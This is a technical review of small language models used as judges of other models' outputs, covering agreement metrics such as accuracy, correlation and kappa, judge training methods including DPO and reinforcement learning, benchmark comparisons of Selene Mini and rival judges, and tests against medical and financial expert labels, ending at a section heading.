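# Small language models as judges: agreement with human experts and results on reward-model benchmarks

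## What a small judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

A language model judge is a language model that grades the output of other language models. It receives a question, one or more responses and a set of criteria, and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a label such as "yes" or "no", or a choice between two responses. Companies use such judges to compare versions of a chatbot and to filter training data. A small judge, here a model with up to about ten billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), costs far less to run than the largest models and can run on the user's own hardware. Only testing can show whether its verdicts deserve trust, and the result depends heavily on what they are compared with.

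### Why models grade models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of using language models as judges, which it called "LLM-as-a-judge". No simple rule can grade a chatbot's response to an open-ended request, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, the way a program can check a multiple-choice answer. Older measures that count the words a response shares with a reference text work poorly when good responses differ in wording. People can judge these responses, but they are slow and expensive. A judge model can handle any number of responses and write out its reasons. The study relied mainly on GPT-4, a large commercial model that users access over the internet and pay for by the token (a word or piece of a word).

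That price adds up. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, write the bill for $N$ judgments as

$$C = N(\alpha B_{\text{in}} + \beta B)$$

where $B_{\text{in}}$ is the length of the prompt in tokens, $B$ the length of the judge's output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the prices per token.

A team at PayPal (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Our Own Jev*) had about 148,000 transcripts of AI coding assistants to sort. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on the market, cost about 6.30 dollars per 1,000 transcripts. A full pass would have taken roughly 1,000 dollars and 73 hours, and the team would have had to pay again whenever its categories changed. Its own judge cost about six cents per 1,000. This hundredfold saving comes partly from the judge's design, which generates no text, and not only from its smaller size.

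The second attraction of a small judge is privacy, because it can run on an organization's own machines and the text never has to leave them. The PayPal transcripts contained source code and internal network addresses, which automatic redaction can miss, so the team ruled out any outside service. Hospitals face a similar problem. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) lists the institutional review, contracts and regulatory checks needed before a clinical note can go to an external model. Running the judge locally also lets its owner decide when to replace it, whereas a provider can change a hosted model without notice.

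Researchers define "small" differently. *Less Is More* (2026), on models for phones, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters, while Laddha and colleagues include models of up to 14 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or about 8 at one byte, which a good laptop can provide. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a typical small judge of that size.

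One reason to doubt small judges is that small models tend to fail on questions that need specialised knowledge or several steps of reasoning, as *HARISSA* (2026) notes while arguing for local models. These are often the questions on which users most want a second opinion.

### Judges that write and models that only score

A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after a critique. A scalar reward model writes nothing and outputs one number for the quality of a response. The two can share almost all their machinery. As a language model reads a text it computes, at each token, a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and its last layer normally turns that list into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a different last layer, in the simplest case a single weighted sum:

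$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the end of prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $w$ is a list of weights learned in training. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) uses this kind of scoring layer to make small models choose among multiple-choice answers.

A reward model compares two responses by scoring each one separately and picking the one with the higher score, as *JudgeBench* (2024) points out. The order of the responses therefore cannot affect its choice, but it gives no reasons for that choice. A generative judge usually reads both responses together. Some judges fall between these two types. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, prompts ordinary chat models for a digit from 1 to 5. The score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one before it writes anything.

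### Three task formats

In absolute scoring, the judge grades a single response on a scale. In one training item for Selene Mini, a novelist wants help with a funny author's note for a comic mystery. The response introduces "a light-hearted anecdote" but contains no anecdote. The scale runs from 1, for no humour or wit, to 5, for humour that fits perfectly, and the reference verdict is 1.

In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user discussing the US central bank's bond purchases asks for three examples of how they affect daily life. One response says three times that the money supply increases. GPT-4, as the judge, chose the other response, which discusses interest rates, inflation and jobs.

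In a classification task, the judge assigns a label. Selene Mini's developers used a medical dataset of conversations between two chatbots, one playing a doctor and the other a patient, in which the judge decides whether the patient uses medical terminology. The label would be "yes" for a patient who reports "dyspnoea on exertion" and "no" for one who reports getting out of breath on the stairs.

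Comparing every pair of responses from ten chatbots takes 45 judgments per question, while scoring each response takes only ten. Scores can also be converted into pairwise choices by picking the response with the higher score, whereas a pairwise choice doesn't show whether both responses were poor. But Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores can miss subtle differences between two responses and are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when one judge replaces another.

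### Accuracy, correlation and kappa

Where every item has a reference verdict $v_i^*$, accuracy is the share of the $N$ items on which the judge's verdict $v_i$ matches it:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[v_i = v_i^*]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When the reference is another rater rather than an answer key, the same fraction is usually called raw agreement.

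For scores on a scale, exact matches are too strict a test, and most studies report the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores $x_i$ and the human scores $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. If people give four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though the judge scores every response one point lower. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first filter, because a judge can pass it while being consistently too harsh or too lenient. Such a bias matters little for ranking responses, but it matters a great deal when a fixed score decides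 whether a response reaches a customer.

Cohen's kappa deals with a different weakness, that of raw agreement. Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time, and more often when one label is common. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\, p_{2k}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items that the first and second raters label $k$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

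Suppose a judge and an expert each label 100 responses "yes" or "no" and agree on 74. If both say "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If both say "yes" 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

| | Both say "yes" 50% of the time | Both say "yes" 80% of the time |
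|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 37 | 67 |
| Both "no" | 37 | 7 |
| They differ | 26 | 26 |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The drop occurs because, in the second case, the judge matched only 7 of the expert's 20 "no" answers. If "no" marks an invented fact or dangerous advice, the judge misses most of the cases it was meant to catch. A judge that always said "yes" would have higher raw agreement, at 80%, but a kappa of zero.

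Real results show the same kind of gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites one study with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are conventionally called "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though these cutoffs have no mathematical basis.

Raw agreement and kappa can differ for reasons other than chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of conversation questions with human votes. It reports 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.41 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, and attributes the difference to chance agreement. But with two equally common labels, 81% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.62. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the 81% excludes comparisons that people called a draw,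 while the kappa seems to include them.

### The human ceiling

A kappa of 0.6 may be poor or excellent, depending on how well people agree with one another on the same task. The human ceiling is the agreement that one human rater reaches with the others. Han and colleagues had three annotators check each answer against a reference, and the average kappa between two annotators was 0.80. By this standard, a judge with a kappa of 0.78 on that task has almost no room to improve.

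For scores, the usual method leaves out one rater at a time. With $k$ raters, let $x_j$ be the scores of rater $j$ and $\bar{x}_{-j}$ the average scores of the rest:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{corr}(x_j, \bar{x}_{-j})$$

Narayanan applies this to 1,600 news summaries that three experts had rated. One expert's ratings correlate with those of the other two at 0.93 on factual consistency but only 0.60 on relevance. A 7-billion-parameter judge reaches 0.64 and 0.53, respectively, so it is much closer to human level on relevance even though its correlation is higher on consistency. The experts saw one another's first-round scores before settling on their final ones, which may have raised their agreement.

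A judge can also exceed the "ceiling", because a single person's ratings contain mistakes and personal preferences, and a judge with less of that noise can agree with people better than they agree with each other. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore separates the level of a typical rater from that of an ideal rater without noise. The ideal rater's correlation with the panel's average is $\sqrt{R_k}$, where $R_k$ is the reliability of that average, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items. For the coherence of the summaries, Narayanan puts this correlation at 0.89, compared with 0.72 for one actual expert. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) similarly finds that agreement between two human markers understates what a machine could achieve, and by more when the markers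 make larger errors.

In the best-known result in the field, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters in 85% of comparisons without ties, while two people agreed with each other in 81%. This shows that GPT-4 is close to the majority view, but not that it is a better judge than a careful person.

Measured agreement also depends on how a study combines several experts' judgments into one reference. The healthcare review describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

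### Three biases and three separate questions

Position bias is a tendency to favour the response in one slot, often the first, regardless of content. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer response even when the extra words add nothing. Of five models in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most tended to favour longer responses and one tended to favour shorter ones. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above that of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) singles this out as a direct threat to the validity of comparisons between models.

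Three measures of a judge should be kept separate: its agreement with qualified people, its consistency when it receives the same input again, and its accuracy in picking the answer that a benchmark marks as correct, such as the better response in each RewardBench pair. One reason is that a biased judge can be perfectly consistent. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had nearly perfect self-consistency, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, but the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Its kappa was 0.41 against the human votes on MT-Bench, most of them from graduate students. On JudgeBench, whose pairs each contain one objectively correct response, it picked that response 64.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The high self-consistency is unsurprising because the researchers ran every model at temperature zero, a setting at which it always takes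 the most probable next token and so tends to repeat its judgments, including its mistakes.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same split in absolute scoring. Two local judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 300 responses three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the same score all three times for 92% and 97% of the responses, but their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.34 and 0.28. The raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them cannot explain the low correlations. The more consistent judge was also the less accurate, scoring responses 23 points too high on average. All the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact correlations may not hold for the output of modern chatbots.

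Some studies report a fourth kind of agreement, between the small judge and a larger model, which doesn't answer any of the three questions. When asked whether a transcript showed coding work, the PayPal judge gave the same label as a frontier model on 83–85% of test transcripts. No person had checked the frontier model's labels. When Weng and colleagues had two frontier judges sort 500 transcripts into 14 categories, the two agreed on only 75%.

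## How small judges are trained and what their developers report

Most small judges learn partly from larger models. People, or sometimes a strong model, supply the correct verdicts. A larger model writes the critiques that lead up to those verdicts, because human critiques are expensive. Selene Mini, which the company Atla released in January 2025, is a typical case.

### Selene Mini's training data

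Atla started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose chat model from Meta, and gathered 16 public datasets with 577,000 examples in the three task formats. According to *Atla Selene Mini*, the developers left out older datasets because weaker models had generated much of their text.

Such datasets usually contain a prompt, one or two responses and a correct verdict. Atla's method also needed a bad evaluation of every item to contrast with the good one. The developers first picked a wrong verdict. For a choice between two responses or a yes/no label, they took the opposite verdict. On a five-point scale, they took a score at least two points from the correct one, so a correct 2 could become a 4 or a 5. They then prompted a language model to write one critique arguing for the right verdict and another arguing for the wrong one. For the comic author's note that contains no jokes, the "chosen"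 critique calls the response bland and gives it 1, while the "rejected" critique praises its humour and gives it 3.

The developers then filtered the data twice. They first scored four of the largest datasets with ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, and dropped examples below a threshold. They set each threshold by training trial models on single datasets, and found that the filter helped some datasets much more than others. Next, they prompted a language model to check whether each critique supported its own verdict. The critique failed this check in 23.7% of rejected evaluations and 0.8% of chosen ones, so arguing for a wrong answer is evidently harder than arguing for a right one. The developers describe removing only the inconsistent chosen evaluations. Some of the remaining rejected evaluations were therefore incoherent, and a judge learns less from those than from plausible mistakes.

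In Atla's final training mix, 70% of the pairs contain a critique and a verdict, and 30% contain only a verdict. Atla took the idea of including verdict-only pairs from the Salesforce team that built SFR-Judge, a rival family of judges. The team's paper, *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), points out that only a few tokens in a long critique decide the verdict, so most of the training signal teaches the model to write fluent prose. The team's 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 80.9% on pairwise benchmarks with verdict-only pairs in its training data and 76.3% without them.

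### The loss function

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. Selene Mini's loss has two terms, a combination that Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had developed for mathematical reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r \mid x)}\right) - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{|y^c|}$$

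Here $x$ is the judge's prompt, $y^c$ is the chosen output (critique and verdict) and $y^r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an output under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability, and $|y^c|$ is the length of the chosen output. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Atla tried 0.5 and 1 and chose 1.

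The first term is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. Each fraction measures how much an output's probability has changed since training began. The term shrinks as the chosen output's probability rises relative to the rejected one's.

DPO's weakness is that only the difference between the two outputs counts. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen output by 5 and that of the rejected output by 25, the difference is 20 and the first term falls from 0.69 to 0.13. By this measure the model has improved a great deal, but it is now about 150 times less likely to write the good critique than at the start.

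The second term, the negative log-likelihood, prevents this by directly rewarding the model for making the chosen output more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss to train a model to imitate examples. The term applies only to the chosen output because it raises the probability of whatever text it is given. If it were applied to the rejected output, it would train the judge to argue for wrong verdicts and work against the first term.

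Pang and colleagues tested the two parts of the combined loss separately on school mathematics problems with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. After one round of training with the combined loss, the model solved 73.1% of the problems, against 61.8% with DPO alone and 65.2% with imitation of correct solutions alone. DPO alone lowered the probability of the correct solutions. Imitation alone raised the probability of both correct and wrong solutions, perhaps because they look so similar.

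Andrei (2024), in *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator*, reports Atla's comparison of training losses for judges. Llama 3.1 8B reached an average correlation of 0.49 on scoring tasks with the combined loss and 0.43 with either part alone. However, DPO alone did best on one dataset, and on BiGGen-Bench the judge did slightly worse than the untrained model. Atla had earlier trained a 70-billion-parameter judge by imitation alone, but in five of six comparisons the team preferred the base model's critiques because the judge's critiques read like copies of its training data.

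*J4R* (2025) describes adding an imitation term as common in judge training. *FairJudge* (2026) still uses DPO, taking the chosen outputs from a stronger judge and the rejected ones from the current judge or a weaker one.

### Prometheus 2, GLIDER, Flow Judge and SFR-Judge

Prometheus 2, an academic judge from 2024, learned by imitating examples that GPT-4 generated. According to *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), each example contains an instruction, one or two responses, a reference response, a scoring rubric, written feedback and a verdict.

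GLIDER is a 3.8-billion-parameter judge from Patronus AI. To train it, Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues (*GLIDER*, 2024) had Llama 3.1 70B generate evaluation tasks across 685 domains and 183 criteria, each with a right and a wrong verdict. The judge also learned to list the words in the response that most influenced its score. Its correlation with human scores on BiGGen-Bench was 0.604 with this list and 0.490 without it.

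Flow Judge, from September 2024, is the same size and has the same base model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5, according to Vaahtio's *Phi-4 as an LLM Evaluator* (2025). Its developer, Flow AI, emphasizes in the model card, *Flow-Judge-v0.1*, how small its synthetic dataset was.

SFR-Judge is the judge most similar to Selene Mini, with the same base model (for its 8-billion version), the same kind of loss and 680,000 training pairs. The main difference is in the bad examples. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B judge every item 20 times and sorted the results by whether the verdict matched the dataset's label. SFR-Judge's rejected critiques are therefore real mistakes by a capable model, whereas Selene Mini's were written deliberately to support a wrong verdict. A further 15% of SFR-Judge's pairs reverse the task and have the judge reconstruct a response from its evaluation.

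It is hard to tell which training recipe is best from these judges because their base models also differ. Pombal and colleagues gave four base models the same training and tested them on MM-Eval, a benchmark that covers up to 18 languages. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.54, and a Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 0.65. The Qwen model had scored 0.66 before any judge training, which was already higher than Prometheus 2's score of 0.61.

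### Judges that reason before deciding

In 2025 developers began to train judges with reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the progression to this method from prompting through SFT and DPO. The judge writes its own evaluations during training, and a reward makes those whose verdicts match the label more likely. A program can check for a match with little compute.

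Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models in two stages. They first trained the models to imitate about 8,700 reasoning traces from stronger commercial models such as OpenAI's o3. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The resulting judge first classifies the request. If the request involves mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its solution. Otherwise it writes weighted criteria and applies them to the responses.

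One example in the RM-R1 paper concerns the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation stage chose a tidy list, although it included symptoms that are not typical of the disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, identified the errors and chose the other response.

The method clearly helped at 32 billion parameters. RM-R1 averaged 81.2 on three reward-model benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for the same base model trained on the same data to give verdicts without reasoning. The gains were smaller for smaller models. The 7-billion version averaged 73.9, while a much faster scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.5. The case for long reasoning is therefore weakest for small judges, which people choose for their low cost. Chen and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, but it produced about two thirds of the total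 gain on RewardBench in their ablation of the 32-billion model.

CompassJudger-2 approximates reinforcement learning at lower cost. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, had a 72-billion-parameter model write eight evaluations of each item, going through the user's needs and the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before the verdict. They kept only the evaluations that ended in the correct verdict and trained a smaller model to imitate them. An extra loss applies to the verdict token alone:

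$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \log \pi_\theta(v^{*}) + \log \pi_\theta(v^{-})\right)$$

Here $v^{*}$ is the correct verdict and $v^{-}$ the wrong one, and the probability of each is conditional on the text so far. The team used $\gamma = 10$, so the penalty disappears only when the correct verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. The penalty addresses the same problem as Selene Mini's verdict-only pairs. It raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, and about two thirds of that gain came from a single benchmark.

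That average put the judge just above Qwen3-235B, a general model more than thirty times its size, which averaged 71.9. However, the team created one of the four benchmarks, using the majority verdict of three large models, including Qwen3-235B, as the answer key. Across the other three benchmarks, the small judge still leads on average, by 76.0 to 75.4, but only because of its RewardBench score, as it trails on the other two.

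Judge training can also make a model worse at following instructions, which matters to anyone who wants a judge to apply their own criteria. RISE-Judge, another 7-billion-parameter judge in the comparison, scored 44% on a test of following instructions, compared with 73% for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. CompassJudger-2, which was trained on ordinary instructions as well as judging tasks, scored 74%.

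### Small judges of 2026

No small judge clearly leads in 2026, partly because developers test on different benchmarks. One of the strongest is Rubric-ARM, with 8 billion parameters. It uses one model to write the criteria for a question and another to apply them, and reinforcement learning improves the two models in turn. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) cites Rubric-ARM alongside FARE, a family of judges trained on several kinds of evaluation task at once.

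Trained judges now have only a small advantage over general models. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, of 60.8 for Rubric-ARM and 60.6 for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model set to reason before answering. On the original RewardBench, the chat model scored higher, 84.0 to 79.4. General models now already have much of the reasoning that RM-R1's developers had to add.

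*RRC* (2026) trains judges of 3 and 8 billion parameters on 40,500 comparisons with human-written feedback, which avoids the invented arguments in Selene Mini's data.

Other small judges don't write critiques. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GPT-4o labelled the 500 responses used to train the probe, at a cost of about $2.43. The probe and an 8-billion-parameter generative judge each supplied the rewards for training another model on science questions. The model trained with the probe scored 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the one trained with the generative judge, and the probe took less than a tenth as long to judge responses.

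The time saving is well supported, but the difference in quality is less so, because GPT-4o also graded the final answers. A probe that has learned GPT-4o's preferences will naturally produce a model that GPT-4o rates highly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns against this kind of circular test and recommends a different judge, or human ratings, for the final evaluation.

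### Atla's results on 11 benchmarks

Atla tested Selene Mini on 11 benchmarks: three for absolute scoring, six for pairwise comparison and two for classification. The overall score is the average of the three task averages. The results are from January 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o models in the comparison.

| Model | Absolute scoring (correlation) | Pairwise comparison (accuracy) | Classification (accuracy) | Overall |
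|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.765 | 0.855 | 0.779 |
| Selene Mini | 0.648 | 0.775 | 0.847 | 0.756 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.607 | 0.787 | 0.854 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (base model) | 0.468 | 0.688 | 0.825 | 0.660 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.477 | 0.646 | 0.436 | 0.520 |

Selene Mini has the highest overall score of the small judges, and Atla called it the best small judge in its announcement, *Selene 1 Mini* (2025). Atla also reported that the model outperformed its base model on medical and financial data, gave stable results across prompt formats, had the top RewardBench score among generative models of its size and ranked first in a public arena.

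Selene Mini scores below GPT-4o on eight of the 11 benchmarks. The gap is widest in absolute scoring, where its correlations are 0.746 against GPT-4o's 0.810 on MT-Bench, 0.613 against 0.690 on FLASK (which rates individual skills) and 0.584 against 0.650 on BiGGen-Bench. Selene Mini scores higher than GPT-4o on RewardBench, Auto-J and EvalBiasBench, which tests resistance to known biases.

It also scores below SFR-Judge on seven of the 11. Its overall lead of 0.007 comes entirely from absolute scoring, and mostly from FLASK. On LFQA, which compares long answers to questions, training lowered its score from the base model's 0.730 to 0.688. SFR-Judge, which has the same base model, fell to almost the same level.

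### How much a developer's table can show

The most informative comparison in the table is between Selene Mini and its base model, both of which Atla tested itself. Selene Mini did better on 10 of the 11 benchmarks. The training helped most with absolute scoring, which people prefer in practice, according to Atla's interviews with more than 100 users.

However, part of that gain may come from giving verdicts in the right format. Atla counted an output as wrong when its program could not extract a verdict from it. A judge that gives a readable verdict on 90% of items and is right in 80% of those verdicts would score 72%. This scoring is fair to a company that needs usable output, but it doesn't separate the ability to judge from the ability to follow a template. Prometheus 2, whose developers never trained it for classification, scored 0.386 and 0.486 on the two classification benchmarks.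 Scores that low on yes/no questions suggest that poor judgment was not the only cause.

Atla's figures for competing models are less reliable. It copied those for SFR-Judge, Prometheus 2, GLIDER and Flow Judge from earlier reports, and its GPT-4o figures match those of Wang and colleagues on all 11 benchmarks. Their paper had circulated since 2024. Wang and colleagues ran most pairwise benchmarks twice, with the responses in both orders, and reported the better result. If Atla ran each comparison once, the copied figures give its competitors an advantage.

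Differences in test set-up can affect scores more than differences between judges. GPT-4o-mini has a correlation of 0.605 on BiGGen-Bench in Atla's table but 0.231 in Deshpande and colleagues' table. On EvalBiasBench, it scores 0.725 in Atla's tests and 0.625 in Wang and colleagues' tests. Averages hide some of this variation. GPT-4o-mini's overall score would be 0.740 instead of 0.743 if Wang and colleagues' figures replaced Atla's. Atla could give results for GLIDER on only four benchmarks. GLIDER, the smaller judge, is slightly ahead of Selene Mini on two of them, FLASK and BiGGen-Bench.

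The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues used 13, and Atla dropped the two that came from the developers of Prometheus. It had a good reason, since Atla's own training data included a dataset from the same source. Prometheus 2 gets 95% on one of the two and a correlation of 0.88 on the other, so including both would raise its overall score from 0.520 to about 0.57, although it would still come last. The weighting matters too. Absolute scoring covers only three of the 11 benchmarks but makes up a third of the overall score. If all 11 counted equally, Selene Mini's lead over SFR-Judge would shrink from 0.007 to 0.003.

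Atla's table gives no margins of error, which are needed to judge such small leads. Wang and colleagues' scores on EvalBiasBench differ by multiples of 1.25 points, which implies that the benchmark has only 80 items. If so, Selene Mini's lead over SFR-Judge there, 0.863 to 0.850, comes from a single item.

Not all 11 benchmarks measure agreement with people. Wang and colleagues' results show that the reference scores for MT-Bench in this format come from GPT-4. GPT-4o may therefore lead on that benchmark because it is related to GPT-4, and Selene Mini's large improvement there, from 0.505 to 0.746, shows that its scores moved closer to GPT-4's.

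Papers in this field continue to compare new judges with old models. *RightDiff* (November 2026) compares its new generative judge with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024.

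## Tests against experts in medicine, finance and law

Small judges have less specialised knowledge than large models, so agreement with ordinary users is weak evidence that they can grade a diagnosis or an answer about a company's accounts. Atla therefore also tested Selene Mini on two datasets with labels from medical and financial specialists. Atla gave Selene Mini and its base model the same prompts, without worked examples, and counted how often each model's verdict matched the label.

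| Dataset and question | Base model | Selene Mini | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD: does the patient use medical terminology? | 0.79 | 0.92 | 13 |
| CRAFT-MD: does the conversation allow a conclusion about the most likely diagnosis? | 0.51 | 0.62 | 11 |
| CRAFT-MD: does the conversation cover the relevant medical history? | 0.62 | 0.68 | 6 |
| CRAFT-MD: average | 0.64 | 0.74 | 10 |
| FinanceBench: does the answer contain invented content? | 0.664 | 0.717 | 5.3 |

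### The medical dialogues

In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) presented CRAFT-MD, a test of how well chatbots interview patients. The simulated doctor–patient conversations that Atla used come from this test. One model plays the patient, working from a written case description (a vignette) and an instruction to use lay language. The chatbot under test plays the doctor and asks questions until it reaches a diagnosis. Medical experts then review a subset of the dialogues. Of the 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 come from questions for the US medical licensing exam and 200 concern skin diseases. No real patients took part, although Atla presents the test as a "real-world" evaluation.

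In one example, the vignette describes a 55-year-old man in intensive care who has had bowel surgery, sepsis and fevers, is tightly wrapped in blankets and suddenly develops a rash. The patient model's replies mention blisters and a hospital stay. The doctor model's questions cover new substances and medications, and its diagnosis is miliaria crystallina, a rash caused by blocked sweat ducts. Any reader can see that the patient's replies contain no jargon. A judge checking the history has to compare the conversation with the vignette and notice that the printed exchange omits the fevers and blankets. Deciding whether the conversation supports the diagnosis also requires knowing that heat and fever are the important clues.

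Selene Mini's accuracy falls in the same order, from 0.92 on terminology to 0.68 on history and 0.62 on diagnosis. The two clinical questions average 0.65, and the terminology question raises the overall average to 0.74. Diagnosis from these conversations is hard for small models in general. In Johri and colleagues' tests without answer options, two older 7-billion-parameter models named the correct disease in only 6.6% of conversations, and GPT-4 in 26.4%.

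*Atla Selene Mini* doesn't give the number of items in either dataset. Johri and colleagues estimate that a run of 10,000 conversations requires 15 to 16 hours of expert review, at about four minutes per conversation reviewed, which implies that experts review about 230 of them. Their detailed analysis with medical experts focuses on skin diseases. If Atla's labels come from that analysis, the medical result is mainly about dermatology.

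### The financial questions and the sample size

FinanceBench exists in several versions. The full collection has 10,231 questions about publicly traded companies, with answers and supporting evidence, and its creators released an open sample of 150, according to *FinTral* (2024). Atla describes a set balanced between answers with and without hallucinated content, meaning claims that the source document doesn't support. That description fits the FinanceBench part of HaluBench, a benchmark for hallucination detectors. HaluBench has 15,000 samples in six parts, according to Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model*. The judge receives a question, a passage from a financial document and an answer, and decides whether the passage supports the answer. *Token-Guard* (2026) describes the questions as imitations of those financial analysts ask.

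*From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Lynx, an 8-billion-parameter hallucination detector from Patronus AI, has an accuracy of 74.30% on the FinanceBench part of HaluBench and 64.80%, 97.70% and 88.40% on three other parts. All four percentages end in zero, which suggests that each part has 1,000 samples.

The number of items determines how much of a score could be luck. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items, the standard error is

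$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. For the difference between two models, the squared standard errors add up. The table applies this to Selene Mini's 0.717 and the base model's 0.664.

| Number of items | Standard error of 0.717 (points) | Standard error of the 5.3-point gain (points) | Gain divided by its standard error |
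|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10,231 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 8.2 |

Researchers usually want a ratio of at least 2 before they rule out luck. The gain in finance meets that threshold with 1,000 items but not with 150. The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent, but they probably overlap because both models judged the same answers. If so, the gain is more certain than the table suggests.

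With 230 medical dialogues, the gain would be 4.0 standard errors on terminology, 2.4 on diagnosis and only 1.4 on history.

The HaluBench version would also change what "expert label" means. Its creators made hard cases by slightly changing the meaning of answers, so the label for each of these answers follows from that change. The financial expertise went into the original question and answer.

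### How large the improvement is

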